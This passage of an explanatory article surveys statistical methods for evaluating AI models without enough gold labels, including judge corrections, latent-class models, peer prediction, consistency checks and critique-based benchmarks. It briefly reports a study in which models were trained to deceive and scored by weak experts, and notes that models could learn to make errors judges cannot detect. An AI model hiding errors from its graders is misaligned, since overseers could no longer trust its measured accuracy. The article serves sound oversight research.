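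Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches for 56 student-judge pairs on MMLU-Pro, which Fiedler also used. Using the judge required fewer gold labels in only 6 pairs, and in none of the 56 pairs on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. The calculation favored the judges because it left out the effort of finding enough right and wrong answers to label.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how many gold labels it saved. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet an evaluator using it would have needed four times as many gold labels as one who counted correct answers using gold labels alone. The largest saving, about 30% of the labels, came when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. An evaluator who wants to know whether a student has surpassed its supervisor usually has a judge weaker than the model it grades.

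### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, a method from 2023, makes better use of the same gold labels. The judge grades a large number of answers, experts grade a small random sample of the student's answers, and the evaluator uses the sample to measure how far the judge's score is off:

estimate = judge's score on the large set + (gold score − judge's score) on the sample

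For the more convincing student, the judge marks 72% of 10,000 answers correct. In a typical sample of 200, it accepts 144 answers, some of them wrong, and rejects a few right ones. The gold labels show that 120 of the 200 are right. The judge has therefore overstated the score by 24 answers, or 12 points, so the estimate is 72% − 12% = 60%. The evaluator doesn't need to know s or α. Because the sample comes from this student's answers, the correction already accounts for its persuasiveness.

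A refined version also decides how much to rely on the judge. If the judge's marks have little to do with the gold labels, the estimate falls back on the gold sample alone. Otherwise, with a very large number of cheap grades, the gold labels are worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their actual number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the gold marks. In the example, ρ² is 0.24 and the 200 gold labels are worth about 260.

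In Fiedler's biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen, unlike the other methods. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when it was actually 4.8, and its 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true value. Getting the direction right improves on the shared correction, but a judge this inaccurate provides little information for a correction to use.

#### Why a judge can't replace most of the gold labels

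*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge's grades can at most double the effective number of gold labels if the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the student's answers. An evaluator who would need 400 gold labels without a judge still needs at least 200 with one, however many answers the judge grades. The result covers every unbiased estimator that uses randomly sampled right-or-wrong marks and does not model the individual questions.

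For example, if a student answers 90% of problems correctly and a judge marks 90% of the answers correctly, the judge makes ten errors per 100 answers. How useful its marks are depends on which errors it makes.

| Judge's errors per 100 answers | ρ² | What 200 gold labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 10 wrong answers | 0 | 200 |
| Accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones | 0.20 | 249 |
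| Rejects 10 right answers | 0.44 | 360 |

Suppose a student answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge agrees with the gold marks 90% of the time. The judge could reach that agreement by accepting every answer, which would make it useless for finding errors. If it instead catches all 10 wrong answers, it must also reject 10 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Even when a student rarely errs, a judge with the same error rate makes as many mistakes, counting false alarms and missed errors together, as there are errors to find.

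Reducing the number of gold labels further requires a judge that is clearly better at marking than the student is at answering. Dorner and colleagues show that, under prediction-powered inference, a judge whose error rate is ε times the student's could multiply the value of the gold labels by up to 2/ε. Cutting the number of gold labels to a tenth would therefore take a judge that makes at most a fifth as many errors as the student.

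Such judges exist where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that has to solve the problem itself to grade an answer can't evaluate a student that has surpassed it. The same limit applies when crowd workers or the supervisor do the grading, since the proof doesn't depend on who supplies the non-gold labels.

Dorner and colleagues also measured how many gold labels could be saved on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test that compares chatbots' replies. Adding a model's judgments helped less than doubling the number of gold labels would have, except when leading models judged Llama-2-7b, a much weaker model. All of these models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on the generation of models, and the 2026 comparison by Choi and colleagues found the same pattern with a different correction.

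Grouping answers by the model's reported confidence before sampling can make the estimate somewhat more precise without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers this way, then drew 200 at random from the groups in proportion to their size. The typical error of the estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, compared with roughly 2.8 points expected from an ordinary random sample. The reported confidence doesn't have to be accurate, as long as accuracy differs between the groups. Drawing the same number of answers from every group raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because too many labels went to small groups and too few to large ones.

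### Inferring error rates from agreement

Another family of methods, *latent-class models*, needs no gold labels. These models treat the right answers as hidden and infer each labeller's error rate from how often the labellers agree. Dawid and Skene proposed such a method in 1979 for observers who classify the same cases, and Hui and Walter proposed one in 1980 for diagnostic tests.

The idea is easiest to follow with three labellers who answer yes-or-no questions. Assume that their errors are independent and equally likely whichever answer is right. For any two labellers, let c be the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

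c₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

The three pairs give three such equations for three unknown error rates, and the solution for the first labeller is

(1 − 2e₁)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose the first labeller agrees with the second on 74% of the questions and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.64, so e₁ is 10%, and the same calculation gives error rates of 20% for the second labeller and 30% for the third. An e₁ of 90% would also satisfy the equation, so the evaluator has to assume that the labellers do better than chance.

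#### When the labellers share errors

Suppose the three labellers are a student that is right on 95% of hard problems, and its supervisor and the supervisor's colleague, who are each right on 70%. The student's errors are independent of theirs, so it agrees with each of them on 68% of the problems. The estimates depend on how often the supervisor and the colleague are wrong on the same problems.

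| Supervisor and colleague both wrong | They agree on | Estimated accuracy of each | Estimated accuracy of student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (independent errors) | 58% | 70% | 95% |
| 13% | 67% | 79% | 81% |
| 20% | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| 30% (identical errors) | 100% | 100% | 68% |

The true accuracies are the same throughout, and only the estimates change. When the supervisor and the colleague are both wrong on 20% of the problems, the method already ranks both of them well above the student. When their errors are identical, it estimates their accuracy at 100% and the student's at 68%, which is the student's agreement score. The fitted error rates reproduce all three agreement rates exactly in every case, so the evaluator can't detect the problem by checking the fit.

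The 13% case corresponds to an error correlation of 0.21, the average that Hossain and colleagues measured among ten language-model judges. Even this modest correlation reduces the student's 25-point lead to 2 points. The distortion would probably be larger among the most accurate judges, whose errors were more strongly correlated. Given these correlations and the shared wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found, independence is a poor assumption for a panel of language models.

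#### What medicine found

Medical researchers use latent-class models when no perfect test for a disease exists, and they have long known that the tests' errors can be correlated. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common causes. Several tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or all of them may miss mild cases. Either way, two tests can agree because they make the same mistake. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* notes that ignoring such correlations can bias estimates of both test accuracy and disease frequency.

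Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that when the dependence is added to the model, the data may contain too little information for a unique estimate. Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible patterns of results. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent. The model without dependence already has seven unknowns, which are the frequency of the disease and each test's error rates among the sick and the healthy. Adding even one term for dependence makes eight.

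Researchers may also not know which dependence between tests to add to the model. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, point out that it is often unclear whether tests are dependent at all, or dependent only among the sick or only among the healthy. Similarly, an evaluator can't tell from agreement rates whether two labellers learned from the same textbook.

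Hui and Walter's design needs only two tests because it applies them to two populations with different rates of the disease. This gives six numbers for six unknowns, provided that each test has the same error rates in both populations. Easy and hard problems can't serve as the two populations, because the supervisor by definition errs more often on hard problems.

#### Adding a few gold labels

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines the approach with a small gold sample. The method takes the probabilities that several classifiers assign to each possible answer and looks for one cluster per true class. Between 20 and 100 labelled examples help establish which cluster belongs to which class, and 1,000 unlabelled examples help determine the clusters' shapes. The evaluator can then estimate how probable each answer is for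 an unlabelled example, and from that how accurate each classifier is likely to be.

Across data from health care, content moderation, chemistry and text classification, the estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates made from the labelled examples alone, and less than half the error of the next best method.

If all the classifiers confidently make the same mistake on 5% of problems, the method puts those problems in the wrong cluster. A sample of 20 gold labels would contain one of them on average, which is little evidence to weigh against a thousand unlabelled examples. The experiments also couldn't reveal errors that the classifiers shared with the reference labels. In the content-moderation data, those labels were human annotators' decisions about which comments were toxic. The method is promising for comparing classifiers built in different ways, but much less so for students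 of the same supervisor.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Yin and colleagues' method uses specialists' partial judgements. Each question has K possible answers, each in one specialist's field. For each question, the evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the answer in that field is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary gold label, while a "no" gives a *complementary label*, which rules out only that answer.

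Let A be the student's accuracy and q the share of questions with a complementary label on which the student avoids the rejected answer. A student that is right always avoids it. A student that is wrong has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the rejected answer is equally likely to be any of those, so the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1). The student therefore chooses a rejected answer on a fraction

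1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

of these questions. Solving for A gives the estimator

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If there are four possible answers and the student avoids the rejected one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 0.70. The 90% figure overstates its accuracy because a student that is always wrong would still avoid the rejected answer two times out of three.

Under Yin and colleagues' formula, it takes (1 + (K − 2)/A)n complementary labels to match n gold labels, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy, matching 100 gold labels takes about 386 complementary labels with four possible answers and about 1,240 with ten.

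In practice the evaluator gets some of each. If one specialist answers one yes-or-no question about each of 400 problems with four options, about 100 replies will be "yes" and 300 will be "no". Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a result about as precise as 178 full gold labels would, which is very useful when nobody could have answered the questions outright.

Multiplying by K − 1 also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. Suppose the specialists wrongly reject the correct answer on 5% of the questions. A perfect student always chooses the correct answer, so it avoids the rejected one on only 95% of the questions. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85 with four possible answers, and 9 × 0.95 − 8 = 0.55 with ten.

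Suppose a student shares the specialists' mistakes, so that it is wrong on exactly the 5% of questions where the specialist wrongly rejects the correct answer, and right on the rest. It never chooses a rejected answer, so the method estimates its accuracy at 100%. Its true accuracy on these questions is 95%, but its estimate is 15 points higher than a perfect student's.

The evaluator must also choose the specialist at random, because specialists who volunteered whatever they could rule out would mostly reject obviously wrong answers. For example, a student might always narrow four options down to two plausible ones and then pick correctly 70% of the time. If the specialists reject only implausible options, the student never chooses a rejected one, so its estimated accuracy is 100% instead of 70%. Yin and colleagues' protocol prevents this by assigning the question before anyone knows how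 easy it is to answer, but it works only if specialists can answer every question they receive.

### Peer prediction

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) ranks models by how much their answers help predict other models' answers. The method, *peer prediction*, comes from research on how to get people to report honestly when nobody can check their reports. It needs several models that answer the same question and at least one other model, the *expert*, which can be far weaker than they are.

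1. The expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer (the target) from the question alone.
2. It then reads another participant's answer (the source) and estimates the probability of the target's answer again.
3. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
4. The evaluator repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and averages each participant's earnings as a source.

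If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 25% before reading the source's answer and 50% after, the source scores log 0.50 − log 0.25 = 0.69. The score is negative if the source's answer lowers that probability. Qiu and colleagues argue that better-informed participants have an advantage, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but people who haven't solved it can't reconstruct the solution.

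Under suitable assumptions, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by misreporting if the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff. The simplest version of the proof assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for participants and experts with different beliefs, as long as the pools are large, come from the same population and differ only within a limit.

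Their experiments suggest that the method resists deception well. When the participants were 5 to 20 times as large as the judge and some were deceptive, conventional grading by a language model did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction remained useful when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. Rewards from a 135-million-parameter expert also restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive.

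Participants are honest here if they report what they believe, even if it is wrong. A group of clerks from the same school satisfies the assumption of shared beliefs perfectly. Suppose ten participants say whether 1900 was a leap year, and nine wrongly say yes. The expert starts with no opinion, but after reading any answer it expects another participant to repeat it with probability 80%. When the expert uses each participant's answer to predict the others' answers, each of the nine earns an average of 0.32, while the participant who correctly says no earns −0.92.

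The dissenting student might earn credit with a fuller answer, though not with a bare "no". If it explained the calendar's rule and added that most people count every fourth year as a leap year, a capable expert could use the answer to predict that the others would say yes. This is the advantage Qiu and colleagues have in mind, but it depends on the student mentioning the common mistake and the expert using that information.

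The guarantee also concerns incentives, so it applies to participants that train on these scores or reason about how to maximise them, and doesn't certify a ranking of models that have done neither. Finally, the scores only rank the participants. No formula converts an average score of 0.32 into a percentage of right answers, so an evaluator who needs the student's accuracy still needs gold labels.

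### What unlabelled data leave undecided

More data or a better statistical model won't always make up for missing gold labels. Judges that compare two answers provide a simple case. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, study a common way of correcting judges that prefer elaborate answers. It models the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, as log-odds, by

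(quality of A − quality of B) + c × (elaboration of A − elaboration of B)

and tries to estimate the bias c from many comparisons.

Suppose a student's detailed answers beat a rival's terse ones 70% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.85. The student may be better by 0.85 and the judge unbiased, or the student and rival may be equally good and the judge may prefer detail by 0.85. Any split between these extremes predicts the same 70%. Comparing more answers doesn't help, because the evaluator can always raise the estimated quality of every detailed answer and lower c, the judge's preference for detail, by the same amount. In 48 sets of real judgements, Xu and colleagues found that the data fitted every value of c equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

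A "debiased" score of this kind therefore depends on an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average than terse ones. The correction helped with several cheap judges on test items designed to satisfy the assumption. On other data, where longer answers were better, it removed real differences in quality from the scores. Xu and colleagues suggest showing the judge the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, so any preference must come from the presentation. They also use a small set of trusted labels to test whether the correction improves the ranking before applying it.

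#### Two worlds with the same data

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a similar result for a student and its supervisor. They construct two worlds in which an evaluator without gold labels would see identical data, but the student beats its supervisor in only one of them.

Three independent coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, describe each problem, and each flip is +1 or −1. The supervisor labels a problem 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can't represent *v*, so it learns to answer 2*u* + *z*. The correct answer is *u*/2 + *v* in the first world and −(*u*/2 + *v*) in the second.

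In the first world, the supervisor's error is 1.5*u* + *z*. Since the coin flips are independent, its average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients, 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The other values follow in the same way.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | *u*/2 + *v* | −*u*/2 − *v* |
| Supervisor's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
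| More accurate | Supervisor | Student |

The supervisor adds *v* to its labels in both worlds. In the first world this is correct, so the student makes an error by leaving *v* out. In the second the supervisor has the sign wrong, so the student avoids part of the supervisor's error by leaving *v* out. The evaluator cannot tell the worlds apart, because the problems, the supervisor's labels and the student's answers are the same in both. Any method the evaluator uses will therefore give the wrong verdict with probability at least one half in at least one of the two worlds.

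An evaluator who knows only the agreement score can't settle this question from the bounds it gives. Li and Cai's evaluator knows much more, including how the student learns and how it would answer every possible problem, and can train as many further students as it likes, but it still can't settle the question. The full example also has a second supervisor, for whom the verdicts are reversed. The evaluator can't tell how to combine the two supervisors, because the best mixture gives the first a weight of 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second.

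Even if the evaluator knew the supervisor's accuracy, they couldn't tell from that alone whether the student is more accurate. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the supervisors' largest error. They cite 2025 experiments by Goel and colleagues in which a student's gains depended on how well it and its supervisor complemented each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

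Li and Cai's theory covers squared error and linear learners, such as a linear output layer trained on top of a fixed network. It doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, in which the whole network changes. All their experiments use synthetic data. The negative result probably holds more widely because its basic argument depends little on linearity. The correct answers and the supervisor's errors can change together in a way that leaves the supervisor's labels the same. The exact number of gold labels an evaluator needs is much less likely to be the same outside the setting the theory covers.

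In the two-world example, one exact gold label is enough, because when *u* and *v* are both +1, the correct answer is 1.5 in the first world and −1.5 in the second. Real labels are noisy, and evaluators may have many supervisors to assess. Li and Cai therefore also simulated how many gold labels it takes to decide whether the student improves on each supervisor, with at most a 10% chance of any wrong verdict. When the same missing information settled every case, 100 to 110 labels were enough for 2 to 256 supervisors. When each supervisor required separate information, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

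## Checking answers for contradictions and surviving objections

Even without any gold labels, an evaluator can catch some wrong answers by looking for contradictions between the student's answers or by having a critic look for specific mistakes in them. Neither method can show that the remaining answers are right.

### Contradictions

Suppose a student gives a 65% chance that a bill will pass this year and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. The correct probabilities add up to 100%, but these add up to 115%, so at least one forecast is off by 7.5 points or more. The evaluator can't tell which, because the true chance of passing might be 65%, making only the second forecast wrong, or 50%, making only the first wrong.

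Subtracting 7.5 points from each forecast would remove the contradiction, but not necessarily the error. If the true chance is 65%, the change halves the error in the second forecast but makes the first, which was correct, 7.5 points too low. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that such corrections may only improve one forecast by making another worse, and argues for also using the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast.

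*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. The evaluator picks questions whose true answers must satisfy a known relation, asks the model each question separately and counts how often its answers break the relation. Each violation proves that at least one answer is wrong. The evaluator has to understand the relation but doesn't need to know any of the answers.

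They first tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Nobody can say exactly what the rating of a difficult position should be, but some pairs of positions must have the same rating. For example, rotating the board should not change the rating if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.

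| Change that should not affect the rating | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's own recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

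Large contradictions were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed checkmate. After the move, it put Black's chance at 0%. A search that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many of the largest ones as random sampling, so evaluators of strong models should not rely on random questions alone.

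Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models on forecasts. Both are long obsolete, so their violation rates are of historical interest, but the checks are still useful. The table shows how often each model's violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change its answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
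| Some quantities only move one way, such as a world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple checks, but hardly better on the last one. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant suspects bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%), it refused bail at first but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. A separate classifier judged whether a case involved a human-rights violation. When the researchers reworded the fact it weighted most heavily, it reversed half of its findings of no violation. Rewording can slightly change a fact's meaning, so Fluri and colleagues checked the rewordings by hand and concede that they may have missed some unsound ones.

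### Consistency and accuracy in forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the forecasting tests to ten relations and measured contradictions in a common unit, the profit a bettor could guarantee. Someone who believes both forecasts about the bill should be willing to pay 65 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Anyone who sells them both tickets collects $1.15 and pays out $1, making 15 cents whether or not the bill passes.

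In their version, prices move as the bettor trades, which makes the guaranteed profit smaller. If the forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its complement probability *q*, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 65% for an event and 50% for its opposite score 0.023. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly the score for 50% and 60%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057 because the first implies an 11% chance of the opposite, eleven times the 1% forecast.

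By this stricter standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, contradicted itself on 58% of the pairs of opposite questions taken from forecasting websites. The result also depends on how the evaluator obtains the probabilities. For opposite questions, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an average violation of 0.293 with probabilities read from the first token of Qwen3.8-27B's answer, but 0.122 with probabilities the model stated in words. The evaluator should also ask related questions in separate sessions, because a model that can see its earlier answers can adjust the next one to match. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats consistency within a single chat as a weaker test.

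Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Across a small set of forecasters, the overall violation score correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The most informative check on the website questions was whether the chance of *P* times the chance of *Q* given *P* equals the chance of both. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the check on opposite questions, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

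These correlations arise partly because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. They don't show that making a forecaster more consistent makes it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with ones that satisfied a chosen relation. The new forecasts violated that relation less often, but they were not reliably more consistent on other relations or more accurate.

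A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks without knowing anything. It fails the conditional check above, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%, and it fails the three-event version too. Those two checks had the strongest correlations with accuracy when violations were measured by profit, so an evaluator who can run only a few checks should start with them.

It may work better to train a forecaster on outcomes and use the consistency checks only to test it. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a 2025 study trained a model on the outcomes of its forecasts and found fewer violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the training had not targeted them. A low violation rate is therefore better evidence about a forecaster trained on outcomes than about one trained to pass the checks.

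### Why consistent answers may all be wrong

Suppose an evaluator asks yes-or-no questions in opposite pairs, such as whether 1900 was a leap year and whether it was a common year. If a student contradicts itself on 10% of the pairs, exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 5% of its answers are wrong. In each of the other pairs, both answers may be right or both may be wrong, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If it never contradicted itself, its accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

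An imitator of a coherent but mistaken supervisor passes every such check. The model that learned to divide by four calls 1900 a leap year, denies that it was a common year, and gives the same answers however the evaluator words the questions. Ranking students by consistency can therefore favour the imitator, just as the supervisor's answer key does. For example, a student that gets 90% of its answers right, with at most one error in each pair of questions, contradicts itself on 20% of the pairs. An imitator that gets only 70% right never contradicts itself if it always gets both questions in a pair right or both wrong.

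Checks are more likely to expose an imitator if they connect the supervisor's subject to something the student learned elsewhere. For example, 1 January was a Monday in 1900 and a Tuesday in 1901. The date moves forward one weekday after a common year and two after a leap year, so a student that knows both weekdays but calls 1900 a leap year contradicts itself. The clerk labelled only whether years were leap years, so the student could not have learned a matching error about weekdays from those labels. But if the student learned the weekdays from a source with the same mistaken rule, it would pass this check.

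### A test based on criticism

Checking for contradictions doesn't help with a single answer, such as a long proof, that the evaluator can't relate to any other. In that case it may help to have other models look for mistakes. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes *Critique-Resilient Benchmarking*, which counts an answer as correct unless a critic can convincingly show that it is wrong. People judge only narrow claims, such as whether a counterexample refutes one step of a proof, so they don't have to follow the whole answer.

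Each round has two models, a *benchmarker* that sets the question and an *answerer* that tries to solve it:

1. The benchmarker writes a question and its own answer. The answerer may object that the question is flawed or the benchmarker's answer is wrong. If the objection succeeds, the question is dropped.
2. The answerer submits an answer. If it fails to produce one, the benchmarker wins.
3. The benchmarker accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or claims a specific error and gives evidence for it. It may also claim that the answer leaves out steps needed to check it.
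4. The two models debate the claim for up to five turns each. The other models in the test then vote as judges. A unanimous verdict stands, and people decide the remaining cases. If they can't, the round doesn't count.

The method suits fields where mistakes leave short, checkable evidence, such as a failing test case or a faulty line of algebra. Marro and colleagues caution against using it where such evidence is lacking, in fields like policy analysis or creative writing.

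#### Turning wins into scores

The scoring model estimates the probability that the answerer wins a round as

P(answerer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the answerer's strength, α is the benchmarker's strength, and δ is the extra difficulty of the particular question. If β equals α + δ, the answerer has an even chance. If β is 2 higher, the chance is 88%. Only differences between the values matter, so Marro and colleagues set the average β to zero. They also assume in advance that extreme values are unlikely, since otherwise a model that won every round would be given infinite strength.

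The benchmarker's strength α combines skill at setting hard questions with skill at finding errors. Marro and colleagues explain that the results can't separate the two, because an answer may survive when the question was easy or when the critic missed a mistake. The answerer's estimated strength rises in both cases.

#### What the experiment found

The experiment used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have overtaken them all. Each of the eight wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it.

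| | Question–answer pairs |
|---|---|
| Planned | 2,464 |
| Question passed the first stage | 1,897 |
| Answerer submitted an answer | 1,819 |
| Benchmarker accepted it | 1,201 |
| Benchmarker claimed it was wrong | 618 |

The model judges unanimously upheld 566 claims of error and unanimously rejected 10. People ruled on only 61 claims in the main experiment, including some about the questions themselves. Answerers won 1,226 rounds, so about 98% of their wins came from the benchmarker accepting the answer, which no one else checked.

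Marro and colleagues checked the scores against the models' results in three mathematics competitions with known answers and found rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. These correlations are weaker support than they seem, because four of the models were very strong and four very weak. On AIME 2025, one of the competitions, the strong group scored 89% to 96% and the weak group 6% to 20%. A method that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each at random would get a correlation of 0.76 on average.

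Scores fitted to some of the questions predicted the winner on the others 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common result. The scores are therefore stable, but they can still reward shared mistakes.

Marro and colleagues then tested whether weak models can judge claims about stronger models' answers. The eight models agreed with the human verdicts on 87% to 93% of the 61 claims. GPT-3.5 reached 93%, although GPT-5.4, used in place of an answer key, accepted only 16% of GPT-3.5's own answers to the questions. This supports the idea that judging a narrow claim is easier than solving the problem. But the human judges were allowed to use language models, so their verdicts may not have been independent.

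A larger comparison with GPT-5.4 is harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 agreed with the models' critiques 88% to 96% of the time, but the reported F1 scores are almost exactly what these rates would produce if every agreed verdict were the same. The figures therefore can't establish that critics recognise both errors and correct answers.

The best evidence about missed errors comes from a consistency check. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions and found 160 (4.2%) incompatible, so at least one answer in each was wrong. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs of the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as critics improve. They may be right, but two models that make the same mistake give compatible answers, and other studies have found that accurate models'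 errors are especially likely to coincide.

None of these tests compares the protocol's verdicts with gold labels for the same questions. An evaluator could do that by running the protocol on problems with hidden gold labels and counting the wrong answers that survive.

### When critics or judges share the supervisor's mistake

The leap-year question shows what happens when the participants share the supervisor's false belief. Suppose the benchmarker asks whether 1900 was a leap year. One student knows the calendar, and the other imitates the clerk. Each student objects whenever it thinks the benchmarker's answer is wrong.

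| Rule the benchmarker believes | Rule the judges believe | Student that knows the calendar | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's | Clerk's | Loses | Wins |
| Clerk's | Calendar's | Question dropped | Question dropped |
| Calendar's | Clerk's | Question dropped | Question dropped |
| Calendar's | Calendar's | Wins | Loses |

If both the benchmarker and the judges believe the clerk's rule, the result is the same as grading with the clerk's answer key. The benchmarker points out that 1900 is divisible by four, and the judges agree that this refutes the correct answer. Making the claim narrow doesn't help, because the false belief is about a narrow point. If only one side is mistaken, the question drops out of the evaluation, and the better student gets no credit for being right.

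Marro and colleagues' method assumes that judges never uphold an invalid claim, and that assumption fails here. Their protocol excludes the two competing models from the panel, but the other models may have learned the same mistake. If they all have, their verdict is unanimous and no person sees the claim. A critic may still be able to persuade mistaken judges with outside evidence, such as the official calendar rule, much as experts often changed a wrong label when an AI agent presented evidence against it. The evaluator should therefore let judges look things up and have people, preferably with different training from the supervisor, review a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

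Weak critics inflate scores by letting wrong answers through, as lenient unit tests do. Suppose that the judges make no mistakes and every student always submits an answer. If a student is right 80% of the time and critics miss the flaw in 10% of its wrong answers, it wins 82% of its rounds. A student that is right only 70% of the time, but makes subtler mistakes that critics miss half the time, wins 85% and ranks higher. Critics that share a student's false belief miss every error that belief causes.

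Marro and colleagues acknowledge that correctness, as they define it, depends on the critics, the judges and the time available, and that an answer that survives today may fail against better critics later. They also accept that the method could give false assurance if models learned to make errors that judges can't detect. The rule against missing steps makes it harder to hide a mistake by being vague, but a model can still argue clearly from a false premise that everyone accepts.

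An evaluator can estimate *m* by planting wrong answers among the student's and counting how many the critics accept. Some should contain the supervisor's known misconceptions, because critics that catch every algebra slip may still accept these misconceptions. Planted errors may be easier to find than the student's own, so the estimate is probably too low. An evaluator who keeps the surviving answers can retest them when stronger critics become available and correct the earlier scores.

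## What a proxy result says about tasks beyond human ability

An evaluator can only measure a student on problems that somebody or something can grade. Often the evaluator wants to know how the student performs on problems that nobody can grade yet, such as whether a million lines of code contain a hidden flaw. The gradable task, or the source of its labels, is then a *proxy* for the task of interest.

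Getting from a good proxy result to the conclusion the evaluator wants takes four steps, and each one needs an assumption.

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The student beat its supervisor on the graded problems | The gold labels don't share the supervisor's errors |
| It would also win on new problems of the same kind | Nobody used these labels to train or choose the student, and it had not seen the answers |
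| It would also win on harder problems of the same kind | Its ability holds up, and the supervisor's errors on them are no easier to copy |
| It would also win on problems nobody can grade | It answers them in the same way, and they don't differ from the graded ones in a way that affects its accuracy |

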